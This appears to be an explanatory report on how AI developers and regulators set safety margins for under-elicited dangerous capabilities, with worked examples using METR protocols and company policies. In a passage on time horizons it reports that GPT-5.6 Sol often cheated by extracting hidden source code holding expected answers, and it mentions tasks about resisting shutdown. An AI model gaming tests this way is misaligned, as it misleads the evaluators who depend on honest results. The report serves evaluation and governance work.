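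Google DeepMind instead creates a "safety buffer" by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, its term for the main capability thresholds. The alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When progress is fast, the company may lower the alert threshold or test more often. It may also move the alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. The buffer can therefore shrink or grow, and the public doesn't know its size at any given time.

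### When a released model has to be tested again

Anthropic's 2025 policy had the clearest rule for a fixed model. It required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the weights had not changed. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvement itself.

Anthropic originally set the interval at three months, then doubled it because the shorter interval led its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. Testing at either interval would have missed the fastest gains by outsiders. Those gains came mostly from setups that already existed, so improving the first test would have helped more than repeating it sooner. Retesting every six months is better suited to catching gains from methods that people develop slowly.

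Under current policies, developers run new tests mainly after changes they make themselves. OpenAI applies its framework again if the earlier report no longer fits after it allows fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features. Google DeepMind tests again when a new version has meaningfully greater capabilities. A better harness that an outsider writes for the same model meets neither condition.

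Both companies have less strict provisions that could cover this case. OpenAI follows developments in elicitation and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". Google DeepMind may draw on outside evaluations and on what it learns from monitoring a model in use. Neither company has said how large a gain outsiders would have to achieve before it retested a model.

An early underestimate can also affect how later models are treated. When a model falls below OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for fine-tuned, compressed or distilled versions of it (a distilled model is trained to imitate a larger one), unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. If the original model was placed below the threshold because of poor elicitation, the later versions may be misjudged too.

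Anthropic's risk reports now cover every model it offers to the public, so they include an older model again every three to six months for as long as it remains on sale. This gives the company a regular occasion to consider new harnesses. The policy requires the company to present evidence about each model's capabilities, but doesn't require it to rerun old tests with new methods.

### What the law adds

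The company policies came before the laws, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. This may help explain why the laws have stricter requirements for publishing a method than for what the method should be.

The AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. The Act does not mention a safety margin for better elicitation, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, does. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

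Signatories to the Code must decide how much of each risk they will accept, and add a safety margin when they compare a model with that limit. The margin must allow for both parts of the elicitation gap (under-elicitation during the assessment and capability gains after it) and for safeguards that may fail. Signatories may go ahead only if the risk is still acceptable with the margin included. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but lets each company decide its size.

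The Code also covers later gains more directly than the company policies do. Signatories must update their assessment when they have good reason to think their justification for accepting a risk no longer holds. Such reasons include new tools, more runtime compute and major improvements in evaluation methods. A developer could therefore have to reassess an old model if a harness greatly improved its hacking, although the developer would be the first to judge whether the change was big enough.

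OpenAI (2026) responded to these rules in May with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis of its own decisions. The new framework uses the Code's vocabulary, has a section on when a systemic risk is acceptable, and sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to explain how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must publish a new report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. The Act doesn't specify how hard they should try to elicit a model's abilities, and they don't have to publish a new report when outsiders build a new harness for it.

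SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, so a vague promise is legally safer than a precise one. A developer that promised a sixfold buffer and kept only a threefold one would be breaking the law, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to take uncertainty into account.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they test whether a model becomes more dangerous when someone runs it with more computing power or combines it with other software. The governor signed the Act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

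### Considering uncertainty and acting on it

A rule that requires a company to consider uncertainty may not change any of its decisions. Suppose a developer treats a score of 80% on a hacking test as a sign that a model has reached a threshold. The model scores 70%, and the testers think better harnesses could add 5 to 15 points, which would bring it to between 75% and 85%. The developer could consider that estimate and still treat the model as below the threshold.

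Under OpenAI's framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action, or it may ask for deeper tests. The group should take the possible 5 to 15 points into account, but the framework doesn't specify how they should affect the result.

At Google DeepMind, a score of 70% might set off the alert. The company would then have to analyse the risk and prepare a response plan, which could involve stronger safeguards or only a new alert threshold. If it still found that the model had reached none of the company's capability levels, it would treat the risk as acceptable.

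Anthropic's 2025 policy would probably have changed the outcome. The company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible methods. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. An ordinary harness that added 10 points would hardly be a surprising advance. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons.

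Under its current policy, Anthropic would explain its reasoning in a risk report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would make the decision. The EU Code would require a margin but let the company choose its size. With a margin of 5 points the result would stay below the threshold, while 10 points would be enough to reach it.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite reduced other automatic consequences too. The original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. This argument concerns competition rather than elicitation, but it also affects how much a safety margin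 can achieve. A company may conclude that a model is too close to a threshold and still release it because similar models are already available.

Companies sometimes act before their rules require it. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was assuming new models could pose a high risk. OpenAI also acted early with GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra* describes the model as meeting the highest threshold "with the right tools and access", so the finding covered the model together with its setup.

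These decisions had the effect of a safety margin, but OpenAI didn't derive them from a stated one. It came closest to calculating one when it rescored Astra's biology test with every refusal counted as correct. That adjusted for refusals, one known cause of low scores, but not for a better harness or for methods that people might find later.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risks of an activity are acceptable, but called them an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review that a model must pass before staff can use it outside research and another before it is released to the public. Doubts about elicitation could change the decision at these reviews, provided the reviewers ask about them and have the authority to refuse approval.

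### What outside testers can check

Outsiders could check whether a company's testers tried hard enough by testing the model themselves, but they depend on the company for access. OpenAI promises independent tests of a model's capabilities only when it decides that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind's policy for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

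Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk report only if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. The policy promises reviewers a nearly complete version of the report and asks for their public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning and ask questions, but the policy does not promise them access to the model. They can't learn from a report how much a better harness would add, which was a problem for the reviewers who suspected poor elicitation of Claude Mythos 5.1.

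OpenAI published terms for outside assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors would examine the company's safety cases and try to get past its safeguards with "grey box" access, which usually means some knowledge of how a system works inside. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for parts of a report to be removed. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that a test used a weak harness, because readers need that information to judge how far to trust the test.

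The same terms define a safety claim as a specific statement that evidence can test, together with its conditions, assumptions and limits. The claim "the model can't carry out this attack" would therefore be incomplete unless the developer also stated which harnesses it tried, how many tokens it allowed, and what kind of attacker it assumed.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company in a secure environment. Their stated task is to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, which is different from measuring the most a model can do. Such access could still help them judge elicitation, because they could look at failed runs as well as final scores.

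Signatories of the EU Code must also arrange independent evaluations, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find qualified evaluators. The value of these evaluations depends heavily on how much time and computing power the evaluators have. ARC Prize had too little time to try Claude Opus 5 at its higher settings, and outsiders soon got much better scores. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network, it published the token limit along with the results, so readers could see that the test had ended while the model was still working.

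## How to set a safety margin

Neither the companies' policies nor the EU Code gives a formula for the size of a safety margin. The nearest thing to a public method comes from METR, which has published an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause serious harm on its own, together with guidelines on elicitation. METR described the recommendations in its guidelines as "reasoned guesses", because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. With some additions from other work, the method has seven steps:

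1. Name the attacker, the attacker's budget and the period the decision has to cover.
2. Get the most out of the model with the methods that attacker could use today.
3. Sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.
4. Estimate later gains.
5. Add the sampling error.
6. Compare the total with the threshold.
7. Set a date for the next test, and list the events that would bring it forward.

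Suppose a company plans to offer a model online. It treats a score of 60% on 200 hacking tasks as a sign that the model has reached the company's cybersecurity threshold.

### Whose effort the margin covers

Goemans and colleagues propose that developers use threat modelling, the study of who might cause harm and how, to decide which actor's resources and what time period a test should cover. They admit that developers may still not foresee everything such an actor could do.

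*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to hacking. Limited testing may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated, but if the attacker is a state, evaluators need to use the best known methods. They also need to quantify the attacker's resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 75% for matching its testing to attackers' resources, but called for more detail on the resources it assumed.

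In the example, the attackers are three skilled criminals with $20,000 to spend on computing in the six months after release. They can download any public harness. They can't retrain the model, because the company keeps the weights.

### Sorting the failures

Under METR's guidelines, testers improve the harness on a development set of tasks and then measure the result on a separate test set. The harness should at least let the model reason step by step, use a command line and manage long tasks. The testers then read the failed runs and sort them into three kinds.

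| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the development set | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it | Count it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that works across tasks | Count it as a failure, or treat it as spurious |

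A spurious failure has a simple remedy that works on almost any task. An attentive person with no special expertise could usually spot it. GLM 5.1's unusable patches and GPT-5's offers of help to an absent user are both examples. A tradeoff also has an easy remedy, but it may make the model worse at other tasks.

The boundary between kinds of failure matters a great deal. When a harness shortens old text and loses important information, METR lists the failure as a tradeoff. A similar fault held back GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where keeping the model's reasoning added about 36 points. Testers who made a reasonable attempt to fix the fault, failed, and then counted such runs as failures would have followed METR's guidelines and still missed most of that gain. METR hadn't tested experimentally whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

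Testers can stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after tackling the five most important causes. If a developer's team can't greatly improve the model in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that large gains aren't easy to get. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress may later make the improvement easy.

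Suppose the model in the example solves 66 of the 200 tasks. The testers find that a tool crashed in ten of the failed runs and count those ten as successes, which raises the score from 33% to 38%. This may be too generous, since the model might have failed those tasks even with a working tool. Rerunning them would give a more accurate figure.

### From a score to a decision

METR (2024) gives two reasons for adding a margin to a capability evaluation result. The developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and outsiders may improve it too, particularly if someone steals the weights. For a fixed model that stays under the developer's control, the margin mainly has to cover better harnesses and more runtime compute.

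A 10-point allowance is slightly more than a better harness usually adds when the original works properly. A 28-point allowance matches the gain Starace measured when Claude Opus 4.7 moved from a plain loop to a planning harness with different tools.

The sampling error comes from testing only 200 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the one-sided 95% margin is

1.645 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.056

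or about 6 points. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the model's success rate on tasks of this kind, in this setup, is no higher than 44%. It would need about 800 tasks to halve the error.

| | Small allowance | Large allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 38% | 38% |
| Later gains | 10 points | 28 points |
| Sampling error | 6 points | 6 points |
| Adjusted score | 54% | 72% |
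| Threshold | 60% | 60% |
| Decision | Below the threshold | Treat as above the threshold |

The same test result leads to opposite decisions. Since 60 − 38 − 6 = 16, the model stays below the threshold only if later gains are smaller than 16 points. The size of the allowance should depend on how good the test was. A 16-point gain would be unusual if the testers had already compared several good harnesses on familiar kinds of task, but it would not be very surprising if they had used one plain harness on an unfamiliar kind, since outsiders have added more than 20 points to several models within weeks.

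Adding the two figures is cautious because it assumes the worst plausible value of both at once. Suppose the company expects a gain of 5 points and takes 10 as the upper limit. If the two sources of error are independent, it can combine them as 38 + 5 + √(6² + 5²), or about 51% instead of 54%. The difference matters little when the allowance itself could be 10 or 28 points.

If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a score is below a threshold, but the 95% interval includes the threshold, METR's protocol requires the developer to run the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. Repeated runs require a statistical correction, because a developer that stops at the first favourable result may have got it by chance. METR expects most of the remaining doubt to be about whether the threshold is in the right place, which more runs can't resolve.

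At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, METR would check both statements later by having another team try to improve the score and by comparing the forecast with what the model turned out to do.

### Why percentage points mislead near the ends

Adding 10 points to any score as a safety margin assumes that each point represents the same increase in danger. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying healthcare robots, makes a similar criticism of margins calculated by subtracting a required rating from a demonstrated one. Ratings may show only which robot is better, not by how much. Adding margins together can also hide a weakness, since excellent navigation doesn't make up for a robot's failure to notice that a patient is falling. With dangerous capabilities, a low biology score could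 instead hide a high hacking score, so each threshold needs its own comparison.

A small gain in a model's success rate can matter a great deal when the rate is near 0% and the user can try again. If the rate rises from 1% to 11%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts rises from 18% to 90%. METR agrees that going from 0% to 10% should ideally count for more than going from 70% to 80%.

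It used average success rates anyway, partly because its tasks are routine steps that a model would have to do reliably to acquire resources and resist being shut down. In a long chain of such steps, gains near 100% matter most. A model that completes each of 24 steps 90% of the time finishes the whole chain 8% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 29% of the time. Going from 70% to 80% per step would leave the chance of finishing below 1%.

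A company can avoid totals above 100% by working with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When Opus's score rose from 56% to 84%, its odds grew by a factor of about 4.1, from 1.27 to 5.25. The table applies that factor to three other scores.

| Score before later gains | After adding 28 points | After multiplying the odds by 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 18% |
| 44% | 72% | 76% |
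| 90% | 118% | 97% |

The two methods give nearly the same result in the middle of the scale, so the decision in the example doesn't change. Their results differ widely near the ends, where adding a fixed number of points can produce a score above 100%.

Multiplying the odds of success by a factor doesn't work for a score of zero, which stays at zero whatever the factor. A company could start from the statistical upper limit instead. If a model succeeds at none of 200 tasks, its true success rate could still be about 1.5%, which the same factor would raise to about 6%. But a harness from Duke University took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, so a formula can't replace finding out why a model scored zero.

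### Task length and a multiplying factor

Task length gives a scale without a fixed top. METR's protocol divides tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. The lowest level covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level's tasks take four times as long as those below. Testers average the success rate within each level, add up the averages to get L, and convert the total into hours:

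H = 4^L / 60

A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0% at the seven levels has an L of 3.34 and an H of 1.7 hours. If a better harness added 20 percentage points at the fourth level, 20 at the fifth and 10 at the sixth, L would rise by 0.5 and H would double to 3.4 hours. The same increase in L always multiplies H by the same factor, so a margin on task length should be a factor rather than a fixed number of hours.

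METR's later reports estimate a time horizon by fitting a curve to the results. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Suppose the threshold is 20 hours.

| | Small factor | Large factor |
|---|---|---|
| Measured time horizon | 2 h 42 min | 2 h 42 min |
| Upper end of the interval | 5 h 50 min | 5 h 50 min |
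| Factor for later gains | 2 | 4 |
| Adjusted time horizon | 11 h 40 min | 23 h 20 min |
| Decision | Below 20 hours | Treat as above 20 hours |

Here the decision changes at a factor of about 3.4. Results from changing only the harness give little reason to use a factor that large. METR found no significant difference between harnesses for two other models, and in a rougher comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse in Codex than in METR's own harness.

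Runtime compute is a better reason for a larger margin. AISI found that one model could complete cybersecurity tasks about six times as long when given twenty times as many tokens. But METR had already allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so applying the full sixfold increase to METR's result would count much of the same gain twice. A tester would need the sixfold factor if they had stopped the model at 2.5 million tokens on a task where more tokens help.

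Multiplying by a safety margin also fails when the measurement is too uncertain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by far more than a factor of 2 or 4. METR considered none of the figures robust and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge the model.

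### Fixed margins, growing margins and repeated tests

A fixed margin is simple to state and easy for outsiders to check. But it treats a model tested yesterday the same as one tested two years ago, even though people have had much longer to improve the older one.

A margin can instead grow with the time since the test. Suppose the company in the example allows 10 points at release and one more for each month afterwards. The adjusted score starts at 54% and reaches 60% after six months, so the calculation also gives a date for retesting. METR's protocol allows up to a month for an evaluation, so the company should start retesting by the end of the fifth month.

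The allowance should probably start high and grow more slowly later, because in the best-documented cases outsiders made large gains within weeks by using methods that already existed. It should also increase when prices fall or a new kind of tool appears.

Repeated testing lets developers measure some of what they would otherwise have to estimate. METR's protocol aims to keep each evaluation below $2 million, so ten a year would cost up to $20 million. Shah and colleagues note that developers can't test constantly, and describe buffers, set in effective compute or in months, that give developers time to prepare safeguards. The margin has to cover the interval between tests and the time the company needs to respond. Even with monthly tests, developers would still need an initial allowance, since Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games rose from 41% to 100% in five days.

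Goemans and colleagues propose continuous monitoring to catch gains between scheduled tests. Developers would follow public rankings of AI agents, such as those for GAIA, SWE-Bench and Cybench, as well as GitHub, Reddit, X and new research papers. They would reassess a released model when someone finds a better way to use it. They could also work with other organisations to track what people build with the model and share information about threats.

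For monitoring to affect decisions, a company would need to specify in advance which findings require a new test. In the example, it could retest as soon as a public harness adds 10 points on similar tasks, because that would use up the initial allowance. Monitoring will miss some gains, since attackers have good reason to keep their methods private.

Forecasts could help set the safety margin, but Goemans and colleagues think it is still difficult to base safety decisions on them. They consider forecasts most promising for runtime compute, where researchers have begun to find regular patterns, and less promising for harnesses. Gains from secret data or equipment are even harder to predict. For those gains, they suggest that developers work with national security authorities to build tests that include the restricted material.

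### Models that no one can withdraw

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or take it offline. Its margin therefore only has to cover the time the company needs to notice a dangerous improvement and act. In the example, if that takes three months, the allowance is 13 points and the adjusted score is 57%, which is still below the threshold.

If the company publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies, so the margin has to cover the whole time that people might use the model. Even one year raises the adjusted score to 66%, without counting retraining. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it for hacking, remove its refusals, and later run it in harnesses designed for its successors. Fine-tuning produces a different model under the definition used here, but publishing the weights makes it possible, so the margin for that decision has to include it.

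Goemans and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their safety case template. They expect the case for an openly released model to require more foresight. For a model the developer can withdraw, they want a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

Being able to withdraw a model justifies a smaller safety margin only if the developer is likely to notice a problem, can act quickly, and is willing to lose the income. Harm may occur before monitoring detects it, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut down a model. Withdrawal also can't erase instructions that a user has already saved. If a thief could copy the weights, the developer should also allow for losing control of the model altogether.

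### What a safety factor needs

Aircraft engineers have used a numerical safety factor for decades. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) generally requires designers of airliners to multiply the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service, by 1.5. A wing part expected to carry at most 100 tonnes must therefore withstand 150 tonnes.

The number is useful because engineers know a lot about the loads. The same rules require them to validate their methods with flight measurements, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. They can also load a sample wing until it breaks. In a NASA paper, Larsen and colleagues describe how the factor evolved over many decades and discuss cases in which aircraft and spacecraft exceeded their limit loads.

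However, a single factor doesn't suit every part. A Code of Federal Regulations rule requires a special factor for parts that have an uncertain critical design value, are likely to deteriorate in service, or are likely to vary because of how they were made or inspected. The applicant must base this factor on things such as the type of test, the inspection method and the share of parts sampled. Similarly, an AI developer that tried one harness should use a larger allowance than one that tried ten.

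AI developers have no equivalent of the flight measurements. They don't know the greatest "load" a model will face, because that depends on harnesses nobody has written yet, and they have few records of how far earlier estimates fell short. Unlike gusts of wind, attackers also search for whatever works. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of at least 24 depending on the scoring rule, and a safety factor of 1.5 would mean little to an engineer who knew the load that imprecisely.

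### Do benchmarks already overstate the danger?

An additional safety margin might be unnecessary if tests already exaggerate a model's ability. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what a model can do in the real world. METR had found that AI agents usually do better on benchmarks than in messier settings. Agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

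The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows their sizes well enough to assume this. METR's argument also concerned models that act without human help, and its report didn't assess misuse. A skilled attacker can supervise the model, correct its mistakes and choose the tasks it does well. A test of finding software flaws can also closely resemble the real activity.

METR also checked several ways in which its raw score might have underestimated the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. OpenAI had also told METR that it had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically.

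METR then projected how far OpenAI's models might improve in six months, and got a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of 12 hours, with an upper limit of 60 hours, which shows how quickly a cautious bound can become an ordinary result. METR's forecast covered new models, though, and wasn't an allowance for better use of a fixed one.

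*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, reports that the leading models could already reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. For a new set of 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, paying two people to attempt every task would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. The post predicts that if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027. Developers could then no longer calculate a safety margin from a test score and would need other evidence, such as trials with human participants or outside reviews with access to company information.

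### Is it wasteful to outdo every attacker?

A very cautious developer could put more skilled effort into elicitation than any attacker would. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could improve safety in other ways.

A safety margin is one way to account for further work on a model without doing all of it. Under METR's guidelines, testers fix the obvious faults, then add a margin for what moderate further effort could achieve. Spending a year building the best possible hacking harness would be wasteful if the model will soon be obsolete. Trying the leading public harnesses and reading the failed runs takes much less work, and that alone would have revealed many of the largest known gains.

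Too little effort in the first evaluation can also make a safety margin inadequate. No reasonable margin added to GPT-4 Turbo's first score of 5% would have covered its later results in the Naptime project.

### Would every useful model cross the line?

With a 28-point allowance, the company in the example would have to treat any model scoring above about 26% as dangerous. With a 10-point allowance, the cut-off would be about 44%. A large allowance could put nearly every useful model above the cut-off, and the company could then no longer use the cut-off to decide which models needed the most attention.

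A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three models in that family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. It released them with safeguards adapted to what each model could do. Such safeguards can also block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers.

The right allowance depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a safe one. If a miss would be nine times as bad, the company should apply the restrictions whenever the chance that the model will reach the threshold is above 1 in 10. The allowance should therefore be large enough that later gains have at most a 1 in 10 chance of taking the model past the threshold. For a model that could help cause thousands of deaths, the ratio would be far higher and the allowance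 far larger. The calculation also requires an estimate of how likely each size of gain is, and too little has been published to make a reliable one.

A company can also respond in stages, using deliberately cautious thresholds as an early warning, as METR's protocol does. As one very conservative bound, METR thought substantial catastrophic risk was unlikely for models with an H of less than one hour, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Today's leading models are far above that level, so companies can no longer use this bound to conclude that such risk is unlikely.

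When a model crosses an early-warning line, METR often recommends pausing to develop better tests before adopting expensive safeguards. In the example, the 28-point allowance could trigger a month of further elicitation by another team, and the company could decide on permanent restrictions after seeing the result. METR acknowledges that developers would then face intense pressure to design tests that gave the answer they wanted, and calls for independent experts to examine the tests and the results.
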